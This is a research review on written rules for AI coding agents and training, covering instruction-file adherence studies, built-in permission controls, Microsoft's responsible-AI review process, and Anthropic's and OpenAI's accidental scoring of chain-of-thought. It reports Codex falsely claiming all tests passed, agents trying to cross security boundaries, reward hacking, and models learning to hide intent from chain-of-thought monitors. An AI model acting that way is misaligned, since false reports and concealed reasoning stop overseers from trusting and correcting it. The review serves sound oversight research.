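McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested some of that advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which the agent wrote or changed 16,050 functions (named blocks of code). The instruction file required a short marker comment at the start of every function. This rule was very easy to follow, and a program could check it. Without the file, the agent never added the marker.

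McMillan varied four things about the file:

- **Size:** the agent followed the rule in 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file.
- **Position:** the rate was 67.7% with the rule at the top and 61.8% with it at the bottom.
- **Number of files:** it was 67.7% with one file and 61.7% with four.
- **Contradiction:** it was 64.1% when a second file contradicted the rule and 63.7% when it did not.

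Chance could explain all of these differences. The evidence that size and contradictions don't matter is fairly strong, but position and the number of files could still have effects of up to about six percentage points. Shortening a file may help the engineer who maintains it, but within this range it seems unlikely to make the agent follow the file more often. The longest file dos Santos and colleagues found had 1,477 lines, which is well outside this range.

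Compliance depended more on the task. The agent followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page, but in only 45.1% when it reworked an existing menu.

Adherence also fell as sessions went on. With each further function, the odds that the agent would add the marker fell by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, an 80% chance of adding it, or odds of four to one, would drop to about 69% after ten more functions. The decline was steep for the analytics page and gentler for the menu, and there was none overall when the agent added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs confirmation.

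If the pattern also applies to safety rules, agents may not reliably follow a rule that matters at the end of a long session, such as running the group error report before proposing a change. A test using one marker comment can't establish whether the pattern extends to safety rules. Most of the sessions also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the rule in about 82% of functions, but it ran in a later version of Claude Code, which could explain part of the gain.

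Following a rule too strictly can also cause trouble. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents the same 278-word rules file and had them work on up to 20 small programs. The share of hidden tests their code passed fell from 98.2% without the file to 90.9% with it. Almost all of the drop came from OpenAI's Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three each changed by less than 2.5 points.

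Two of the rules conflicted. One required protection against repeated requests, such as a payment sent twice, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Codex added the protection to parts of the programs where the task had not specified it, and this caused failures in the hidden tests. The file also required agents to choose the strictest reading when in doubt, so Codex had some justification. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. An engineer in a hurry might well have accepted such a report.

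Dhuri also tested whether the file kept agents within security boundaries. Agents tried to cross a boundary in three of 45 runs without the file and two of 45 with it, too few to show a difference. A separate filter blocked all five attempts. A mistake in the script put both groups behind that filter wherever it was in use, so the results can't show how many attempts would have succeeded without the filter.

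### Which prohibitions have a built-in control

Claude Code enforces permission rules outside the model. A "deny" rule blocks an action, and an "ask" rule holds it until a person approves. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined how many written security rules have an equivalent among these permission rules and Claude Code's other built-in controls.

Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026 and searched them for words such as "must" and "never". A language model picked out 870 security rules and matched them with Claude Code's documented controls. A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including any conditions and who had to approve the action. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers.

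By that standard, an estimated 4.4% of the rules had a match (95% confidence interval: 2.6% to 6.7%). Looser standards produced estimates of up to about 16%. The table paraphrases four of the rules.

| Written rule | Built-in control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not run the command that shows stored credentials** | Deny rule | The control can recognise the command |
| **Commit and push code only when asked** | Ask rule | A person approves each time |
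| **Never commit secrets** | None | The controls don't read the contents of a change |
| **Delete the team only after all its members have shut down** | None | The controls can't see whether they have |

You can't tell from a rule's wording whether the product can enforce it. An engineer who writes "never" in capital letters isn't warned if the product can't enforce the rule, and may believe the problem is solved. Writing the rule is also much quicker than reading the permissions documentation, which matters when a release is due.

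A rule without a match may still be protected by a scanner or test elsewhere. Yan did not look for these or measure whether agents obeyed the rules. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of complete files. Even so, most of the rules it found clearly depend on either extra code or the model following them.

### Written rules against outside checks

ContextCov (Sharma, 2026) is a program that uses language models to extract rules from an instruction file and generate code that checks whether the agent follows them. Some checks intercept commands before they run. Others inspect the code the agent has written or the dependencies between parts of the program. For example, the instruction file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids a certain command for compiling code. If an agent tries that command, ContextCov returns an error message with the rule and the correct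 alternative.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 real software problems from 12 Python projects. The agent used the same model and instruction files in three setups. In the first, it had only the rules in its prompt to guide it. In the second, another AI model compared its work with the rules and gave feedback. In the third, ContextCov's checks provided the feedback. The agent had up to five rounds of correction in the second and third setups.

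| | Rules in the prompt only | Feedback from an AI critic | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final changes with no violations** | 201 of 300 (67.0%) | 151 of 300 (50.3%) | 265 of 300 (88.3%) |
| **Average violations per change** | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| **Problems solved** | 159 (53.0%) | 157 (52.3%) | 172 (57.3%) |
| **Average time per problem** | 5.5 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

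The share of code changes that broke at least one rule fell from one in three to about one in nine, a drop much too large to be due to chance. With outside checks, no violations of the rules about commands or program structure remained. The agent also solved slightly more problems, though each took about a minute and a half longer.

The comparison favours ContextCov. Its agent could revise its work against the same checks that later scored it, while the agent with only a prompt never saw them. Scoring by independent reviewers would be fairer. Some of the checks were also wrong. People who examined 384 violations that ContextCov had reported in the projects' existing code agreed with about 83% of them. If about 17% of the 99 prompt-only failures were also false alarms, the prompt-only score would rise from 67.0% to about 73%, still well below ContextCov's 88.3%.

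The third is the most important for safety guidance. The projects had no instruction files of their own, so Sharma had a language model write them from the projects' documentation and settings. Many of the rules came from sources such as linter configurations, which already suit automatic checking. Yan's results suggest that real security rules are often harder to check, so outside checks would probably have a smaller advantage with them.

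The AI critic's low score suggests that extra rounds of feedback don't explain the improvement. But that score may be wrong, because Sharma gives identical figures for the critic under ContextCov's checks and under the critic's own review. The critic also didn't increase the number of problems solved, which is a separate measure.

### From one sentence to a setting and a test

Suppose the bank's instruction file contains the rule "Never remove the age column from the test data." The bank can enforce most of this rule in two steps.

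The first is a permission setting that prevents the agent from editing files in the test data folder. It takes a few minutes to set up and stops the agent from changing the column directly. Unlike the written rule, it also blocks harmless edits such as fixing a typo, but the agent should rarely need to change this data.

The setting doesn't cover a script that removes the column, because a permission rule, like an approval prompt, goes only by the script's name. The second step is therefore an automated test that opens the data before each release and fails if:

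- the age column is missing
- any applicant's age is blank
- there are fewer than 1,000 applicants aged 60 or over

This test catches the missing column however it disappeared, even if an engineer deleted it. It takes effect later than the permission setting, so the team may need to restore the data from an earlier copy. The test also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Zarzycki found that 4.9% of the files with rules about writing tests include a rule against weakening a test to make it pass, presumably because some agents had done so.

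The sentence and the reason for it should stay in the instruction file. An agent that knows why the column matters may avoid the blocked action, and an engineer who knows why is less likely to switch off the test when it fails an hour before a release.

### The case for written rules

McMillan's results also show how much a sentence can change an agent's behavior. The agent added the marker to about two thirds of its functions when it had the file and to none when it didn't. That rate may be good enough for a preference, but missing a third of cases is a serious gap for a rule that protects customers.

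In real projects, agents may break written rules less often than these experiments suggest. Ghimire and Damian followed 7,480 later changes to code covered by the rules they had studied. They confirmed new violations in five of the 1,728 changes made with an agent's help (0.29%) and nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%). The difference could be due to chance. Many of the changes may have involved no reason to break a rule, so these percentages are not comparable with McMillan's.

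Research on whether the files help agents complete their work is mixed. According to Ghimire and Damian, one study found that AGENTS.md files reduced agents' running time and the amount of text they produced, while others found higher costs and little or no gain in success. Another study found that prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", were the most helpful kind of rule. But Zarzycki notes that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones in that study, so the rules' content may not explain the benefit. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, detected no improvement in correctness across three Python projects, but found that one way of supplying the file reduced unnecessary test runs. These studies measured completed tasks and costs, which are poor measures of whether an agent follows a safety rule.

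The best argument for written rules is that many requirements need judgement. For such rules, ContextCov has a language model review the code and issues a warning instead of blocking the change, because the model may be wrong. Its stricter checks can also go too far. For example, it interprets "Use pnpm" (pnpm is a tool for installing code libraries) as a ban on three similar tools throughout the project, even if the author meant only one folder.

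The bank might have a rule against using data that stands in for age. Pension income would probably count, since most people who receive a pension are older, but it also shows whether an applicant can repay a loan. A program could flag any column that closely tracks age, but it couldn't decide whether the bank should use that column. If the prompt includes the written rule and the reason for it, an agent might at least raise the question in its plan, before building a model that depends on the answer.

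## Reviewers and advisers who work inside product teams

When a coding agent asks an engineer whether a bank's loan model should use pension income, the engineer may know the data well but know little about age discrimination. Companies can provide a better-informed reviewer in several ways, which differ in who requests the review, when it happens and whether the reviewer can stop a release.

| Arrangement | Who asks for the review | When it happens | Power over a release |
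|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialist on the team** | Colleagues, or nobody if the specialist speaks up unasked | At any point in the work | Usually only persuasion |
| **Champion**: a trained team member who also has another job | Colleagues, or a company process that assigns the champion | From design to release | Can refer a case to someone with more authority |
| **Central review office** | The team, because company rules require it | Ideally during design, at the latest before release | Can often set conditions or refuse |
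| **Outside assessor**: an expert from another organisation | The company | Once there is a system to test | Usually none, though the company may act on the findings |

A team may deal with more than one of these. At Microsoft, champions in the product groups work with a central Office of Responsible AI.

### Champions and sensitive-use reviews at Microsoft

Microsoft started its responsible-AI champions programme in 2020. In training material for other organisations, Microsoft explains that leaders nominate champions from engineering and field teams. Champions raise awareness of the company's AI principles, help teams apply its rules, advise managers and pass on difficult cases. They do this on top of full-time jobs, and their role is to inform decision-makers "instead of policing". Software companies have a similar role, the security champion, a developer who promotes secure coding within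 a product team.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes how champions work in the company's IT division, which had more than 80 AI projects under way. While designing a system, a team registers it in an internal tool and names the champion who will review it. For a fuller assessment before release, the team documents the data, the possible harms and its remedies. If the project uses generative AI or is especially sensitive, experts from the central office, security and privacy take part.

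Early registration puts a reviewer in touch with a team before the team has made most of its choices. At the bank, a champion could ask about the age column while the team still had it. However, the IT division chose early adopters and enthusiasts as champions, so the programme depends on them to influence less interested colleagues. According to the article, teams now value the reviews as help from a trusted partner, but it supports this with quotations from Microsoft staff rather than figures.

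The most serious projects go to a central programme called Sensitive Uses. Employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict someone's human rights

The bank's model would qualify under the first of these, since it helps decide who gets a loan.

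Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 sensitive-use cases from July 2025 to June 2026, and over 1,900 since 2019. Microsoft's first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* counted 300 in 2023. More than 30% of the latest cases involved agents or other systems that act with some independence, and nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers.

In the same year, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review. Assuming 250 working days, reviewers received about ten of these a day, plus almost two sensitive uses. To handle this volume, Microsoft asks employees a few factual questions about each generative AI project and uses the answers to decide which requirements apply. This may help with the problem Nahar and colleagues observed, because an engineer who sees no ethical concerns in a project can still answer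 factual questions about it.

These totals measure the reviewers' workload, not how many projects they changed, delayed or stopped. Microsoft (2021) did report turning down some projects after sensitive-use reviews, and said that some of those refusals had become new limits on what it would build.

### Three requests from a police customer

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows one customer's request through the process. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported all three uses through a central submission tool, which sent them to the local champion.

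The champion gathered the facts with the central office, the account teams and the customer. The next step in such a review is to look for guidance from similar cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the champion takes it to a working group of Aether, Microsoft's advisory committee on AI ethics. All three uses went to that group.

The group refused to support using the technology in traffic stops because it was not mature enough to prevent serious harm when it made mistakes. Police might arrest the wrong person, and such systems were more likely to misidentify women and minorities. Microsoft explained this to the customer, who dropped the idea. The group allowed a trial version for the two prison uses, provided people kept control of the system, prison staff received training, and the customer came back to Microsoft before using it for anything else.

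This is good evidence that people can consider context. All three uses involved matching faces to identities, so a program that inspected only the code might have found little difference between them. The reviewers considered where the system would operate and what would happen after a mistake. It was also easier to refuse because the review took place before Microsoft had agreed to build anything. A team that has spent months on a product and announced a launch date has much more to lose.

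### How reviews changed two products

The Smart Impression feature uses a language model to draft the summary of a radiology report from the radiologist's findings. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the Sensitive Uses team helped the product team identify the feature's risks, including summaries that didn't match the findings, and then issued requirements.

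To meet the requirements, the product team kept the feature off by default, so it writes a draft only when a radiologist asks for one. The draft can't enter a patient's record until the radiologist reviews and approves it. The team also added a way to report problems and wrote documentation on the feature's limits. Practising radiologists helped evaluate each new version for errors, such as leaving out where in the body a finding was.

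More than 100 radiologists took part in a private trial that covered 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. The drafts may have been good, but busy radiologists may also have stopped reading them closely, as many Claude Code users seem to have done with approval prompts.

Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, also went through a sensitive-use review. As a similar safeguard, it needs the user's approval to send or change anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. A reviewer who requires human approval should also ask how many approval requests each user will get in a day.

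The review of Copilot for Security, which helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, began early in development. With their champion's help, the engineers realised that the project might count as a sensitive use and submitted it. Analysts may find offensive content or malicious code in the material they examine, so the team designed the product to show such content only on request. It also changed the product's messages to discourage analysts from relying too heavily on its answers.

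Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and none of them shows what the team would have released without a review. The radiology team, for example, might have required a signature anyway, since radiologists normally sign their reports. The accounts do show reviewers asking for specific changes and product teams making them, which most studies of checklists can't show.

### Advisers who have to persuade

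Many advisers work without such a process. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. All had worked on AI fairness with colleagues in other roles, and many had taken on the extra job of helping those colleagues understand each other.

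One product manager turned regular team meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where engineers and product staff looked at the model's errors together. At the bank, a data scientist could present the error rate for older applicants, and someone from customer service could explain how a wrong refusal affects a pensioner. A designer in the study used a deck of cards with a hundred questions about values and ethics to start similar discussions.

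Others added fairness to a review their company already required. A data scientist had written a checklist on racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt it. The company did require every team to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching an AI feature, so the data scientist and a teammate added fairness questions to it. People from other teams then began to ask how they could work on fairness.

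Deng and colleagues call this "piggybacking". It puts questions in front of people who would never have opened a separate checklist, with almost no extra meetings. But people can treat a required form as box-ticking, and interest from other teams doesn't prove that any product changed. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted leaders to provide proper resources. It is also harder to copy in a small company, which may have no privacy process to build on. The participants who used this method all worked for companies with at least 25,000 employees.

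Some advisers persuaded colleagues with numbers. One product manager scored features from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those without a fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Several participants worried that such numbers left out much of what fairness means. A team could raise its score by running an analysis, even if it ignored the result.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that advisers also had to choose their words and allies carefully. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence in a team before presenting results to it. Product staff were mostly friendly, but the advisers lacked the authority to require changes. One former adviser said that no vice-president would defend the team if it got in the way of a launch.

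Some managers never ask for advice. A director at a large technology company told the researchers that he had never needed its fairness team, and that a small team could not audit every product. He said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Managers like this are unlikely to invite a reviewer, which is a good reason to make some reviews compulsory.

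### Late requests and personal risk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, so the study may have missed people in the most difficult positions. It may also have attracted people who were unhappy with their employers.

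Participants had good experiences when teams consulted them while a product was still an idea. But teams often came to them much later, after training the model and shortly before deploying it. If a specialist at the bank sees the 20% error rate on the ninth day of a ten-day cycle, the team must either delay the release or accept the problem. On the first day, the same specialist could have asked for better pension data. One participant thought this delay caused much of the anger teams felt towards ethics reviews, and that earlier contact would prevent it.

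Advisers who depend on personal relationships also lose influence when a company reorganises, because an agreement with a friendly manager may end when either of them leaves. An intern in the study had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects colleagues had already tried. Automated tests are less vulnerable to reorganisation because they keep running after their authors move to another team.

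In 2019, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied the people responsible for ethics inside technology companies, whom they called "ethics owners". As Ali and colleagues summarise it, they identified three beliefs that conflict with this work: technological solutionism (faith in technical fixes), meritocracy (faith in the judgement of talented people) and market fundamentalism (faith in the market as the final judge). From their own interviews, Ali and colleagues add practical obstacles such as launch dates, performance targets and reorganisations.

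These obstacles can make a company's problem a personal risk for the employee who raises it. A participant who had worked at a large technology company said that calling loudly for "more brakes" was risky because the process had no place for it. Another participant, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left the company. He expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. He also said that people in this position are often too junior to decide whether to stop a product.

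The burden can be heavier for people from marginalised groups. Participants said those who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to the work, and so the most likely to speak up and face the consequences. A machine-learning engineer in Deng and colleagues' 2023 study said that, as a woman of colour, she felt uncomfortable lecturing others about why fairness should be a priority.

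Much of the work is also easy to overlook. The same engineer wrote introductory material on fairness in her spare time, and it could need several major revisions in one week to stay current. Most participants' companies did not count fairness work in annual performance reviews. When a designer arranged a second workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether the team hadn't already found the answer at the first one. The researchers connect this lack of recognition with press reports of burnout among responsible-AI staff, though they did not measure burnout.

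Microsoft's champions face part of this problem because they too have other full-time jobs. But they can refer difficult cases through the formal process, so they don't have to confront a product manager alone. The company also updated its whistleblower policy in the past year to cover concerns about AI. This may protect someone who reports a problem, but it doesn't give champions more time for this work or make managers count it towards a promotion.

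### Do people handle context better than tools?

People can ask whether a product should exist, a question that testing error rates can't answer. Several participants in the study by Ali and colleagues described problems where the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature. The decisions on facial recognition also support this point. A person with time and knowledge seems clearly better than a linter for such broad questions.

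Providing enough of that time is difficult. Suppose the bank has one specialist for ten lending teams, and each team releases a new model every ten working days. The specialist would have one day for each release. If every team released a new version daily, the specialist would have 45 minutes for each, even with no meetings. A shortage like this pushes reviewers towards the quick, superficial checks they are supposed to improve on.

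Reviewers may also disagree, as the people who rated harms in the Farsight study did. Microsoft's practice of looking up earlier decisions should make its reviews more consistent, if the earlier decisions were sound.

Good advice may have no effect. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not carried out. The survey shows that this experience is common, but not how often companies ignore recommendations, since one rejected recommendation was enough to count. Facebook's on-call security engineer, by contrast, could block a risky change as part of a paid job.

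Neither the two interview studies nor Microsoft's published cases compare similar teams with and without a reviewer. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found that controlled experiments are rare in this field. Comparing existing teams would be misleading because companies send their riskiest projects to reviewers, so reviewed products could cause more harm than others even if every review had helped.

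A company introducing champions gradually could run a fairer test by choosing at random which teams got one first. It could then count how many releases each group changed or delayed, and have people who didn't know which teams had a champion check a sample of products for problems. For the bank, a cheaper step would be to automate the comparison of error rates in every cycle. The specialist could then spend the day on questions that can't be tested automatically, such as whether to use pension income.

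### Outside assessors

Companies also bring in assessors from other organisations. Apollo Research has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the year before its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that look for general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, such as biological and cyber weapons.

NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, tried to get the image generator Microsoft Designer to illustrate false claims about politics and elections. Microsoft reported that 12% of the 275 images contained problematic content. After the company improved its filters and ran the same prompts again, the share fell to 3.6%. The improvement could be smaller on prompts Microsoft had not already seen.

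These assessors are independent in a way a champion can't be, because the product team's managers don't decide their promotions. They may also find weaknesses that employees have learned to accept. But they judge the company's systems and safeguards and don't advise engineers on daily choices. An engineer about to delete a column of test data would still need a colleague, a warning or a test to catch the mistake.

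## A training rule that AI labs broke by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI both had a rule that the code scoring a model during training should not have access to the model's written reasoning. In 2026, both companies disclosed that they had accidentally broken this rule while training models that customers later used. The disclosures show how a written safety rule worked in practice at companies that researchers seldom get to study.

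### Why labs keep reasoning out of the score

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. The task and its scoring code are part of a training environment, and a company may use a great many environments.

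Models sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is hard to catch from the finished work alone. As OpenAI pointed out in 2025, a person can't realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a very capable model. Reading the model's reasoning can be much quicker, because it may include an explicit plan to cheat.

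Suppose a model writes that it will make the tests pass without fixing the bug, and then does so. If the scorer reads this and gives the attempt a low score, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to stop mentioning it. Either change could raise the score, so engineers couldn't use the score to tell which had happened.

OpenAI reported this problem in its research, which thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Training a model's reasoning to meet particular criteria could improve results in the short run, but it did not remove all misbehaviour and could "cause a model to hide its intent". OpenAI recommended that no developer put strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of its most advanced models.

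Google has since measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. During training, the share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of reward hacking also became more common. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, that share stayed about the same. This is only one experiment, but the comparison makes it likely that the exposure caused the change.

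### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's rule was not always clear. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, lists three incidents at the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the earliest, Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to scoring, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the model's abilities and safety. In December 2025, the company added a paragraph clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

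The first report of an error came two months later, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The company said it had tried to avoid directly influencing the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, but a technical error let the reasoning affect the score in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Most of these episodes came late in training, and all involved a simulated user who wanted a long report on a topic related to misuse.

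The second error was far larger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, disclosed that scoring code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

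When Anthropic reported the tiny error in Opus 4.6, it had apparently not yet found a much bigger one in the same model. The company did not give a separate figure for Opus 4.6 in April, but if the share was also about 8%, the bigger error affected at least 800 times as many episodes as the tiny one.

Before training, Anthropic inspected its environments for opportunities for reward hacking and for instructions that didn't match the scoring, and fixed numerous problems. Its description of this inspection doesn't mention checking for exposed reasoning. A team whose environment passed could easily have assumed it had no other problems.

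Anthropic attributes the larger exposure to "a technical error" and redacted some of the surrounding text to protect its intellectual property. It does not explain in that account who made the mistake, how anyone discovered it or what the company changed. It acknowledges more generally that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk with Mythos Preview but reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable models.

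Anthropic does not blame the scoring errors on deadlines. Its system card for Opus 4.6 does mention time pressure, but in a different context. Staff had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it, and Anthropic warned that teams on tight schedules might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

### How OpenAI found its own violations

traeai's *Greg Brockman on X*, a summary on a news aggregator, explains that OpenAI also avoided penalising a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, to keep the reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour. The company still found that it had accidentally scored a limited amount of reasoning, which had affected released models.

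*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research's assessment of OpenAI's published analysis, describes the accident. OpenAI uses language models as graders that read the record of an episode and score it. In some of the training for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, these graders could also read the model's reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though Redwood could not tell whether that meant 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or 1.5% of only part of it.

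OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on reasoning. It scanned past training runs with the system and found violations that had gone unnoticed when the models were released. If OpenAI also runs the system on new training, it could stop the problem from recurring.

The result also contradicted Redwood Research's earlier post about Anthropic, which had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard to enforce the rule. Their work may well have prevented other violations, but only a search of the training runs revealed the ones that got through.

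The people responsible for safety reports at both companies clearly knew the rule, but the engineers who built the faulty environments and graders may not have. Even an engineer who knew the rule could break it, for example by passing a complete record to the scorer without realising that it contained the reasoning.

### How much damage the errors did

OpenAI investigated whether the exposure had made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood Research describes its evidence:

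- Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that didn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly.
- The models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
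- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately scored reasoning and looked for changes in it. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

The monitorability score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, and is meant to measure how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Redwood had no major objections to it.

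Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. Some doubt remains, partly because the comparison between graders could have missed a disagreement in 1% of cases, and a small bias can matter if training repeats it often enough. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If so, 1.5% of the run would be 150 billion tokens, and 1% of those would be 1.5 billion.

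The experiments may also have tested the wrong things. They showed that some features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, changed little under this amount of training. A model's willingness to mention something rare and worrying might change faster. Redwood put the chance that the exposure had suppressed such statements at about 3%, with a question mark after the figure.

The draft of OpenAI's analysis that Redwood first read lacked crucial information. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but it could not reveal the amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood thought the analysis looked very reasonable if readers gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but would not convince anyone who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

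The effect on Anthropic's models is less certain, and Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader argued that the error probably did nothing, because scores on office and computer tasks depend on whether the model finished the job. Another replied that a scorer might also apply general rules about good behaviour and mark down a stated intention to cheat.

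Both could be right about different environments. A program that only compares a final number with the correct answer would give the same score whether or not it had access to the reasoning. But Anthropic reports that preference models, which judge the quality of a response, had access to the reasoning in some cases. The reasoning is much more likely to have affected their scores.

The two companies also relied on this property to different degrees. Anthropic's risk assessment relied on it little. The company wrote that it had little confidence that any advanced model would describe its own reasoning fully and accurately, and that monitoring the reasoning was not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intentions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, its arguments that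 a system is safe enough, and reports that the company has relied partly on reading the chain of thought.

Following the rule perfectly would not guarantee honest reasoning either. Redwood points out that models also learn from the output of earlier models and may pick up their habits. Training on a model's answers can change its reasoning too. Redwood thinks these effects could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental scoring, and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on this one rule.

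### Redwood's criticism and the cost of prevention

Redwood Research mainly criticizes Anthropic for making a similar mistake again. It argues that after finding the smaller error, Anthropic should have reworked its process, at least to prevent this particular fault. Redwood worries more about future models, because companies will base release decisions on safety tests, which can be misleading if training has accidentally taught the model to look good on them. It also expects such errors to become more common as companies let AI systems do more of the development.

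Redwood tempers this criticism by crediting Anthropic with disclosing the errors, which allowed outsiders to examine them. It also assumes that protecting readable reasoning was not one of Anthropic's top priorities, because the risk assessment relied so little on it, and does not treat the errors as typical of the company's safety work.

Redwood offers what it calls wild speculation about how the errors happened. It suggests that many groups were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was directly responsible for preventing this. It also suspects that Anthropic may not have clearly told everyone that exposure was a problem. This explanation is plausible and fits an error confined to a few kinds of task, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

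Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work. Setting up a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken "a couple person-weeks", which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

But this is an outsider's estimate for a now well-known fault. Before the error, this was one of many rules that someone could have broken. If a lab had 50 such rules and each took two person-weeks to check, checking them all would take 100 person-weeks, or about two years of one engineer's time. A large lab could still do this, but somebody would have to make it a priority.

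### What a spot check would have caught

Redwood suggests a simple manual check, which is to read exactly what the scoring code received in 100 random episodes. If a fault affects a share *p* of episodes, the chance that none of *n* random episodes contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault in 8% of episodes, the chance that the check misses it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000.

The same check would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's smaller error. At 0.01%, the chance of missing it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

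| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 episodes miss the fault | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| **8%**, Anthropic's larger error | 0.02% | 36 |
| **1.5%**, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22% | 199 |
| **0.01%**, upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error | 99% | About 30,000 |

At two minutes per episode, reading 100 would take a little over three hours, which fits Redwood's estimate. Reading 30,000 would take 1,000 hours.

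These figures are for a reader who recognises the fault every time. If the reader noticed it in only half of the affected episodes, the chance of missing the 8% error would rise to 1.7%, which is still low. A reader who hadn't been told to look for exposed reasoning might see it in about eight of the 100 records without realising that anything was wrong. Redwood's own estimate also applies only if the reader knows what to look for.

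The check may also come too late for the first model, because a company may not have a representative set of episodes to sample before its first big training run. Sampling during or after that run can still help protect the next model. In Anthropic's case, checking Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 might have protected Mythos Preview.

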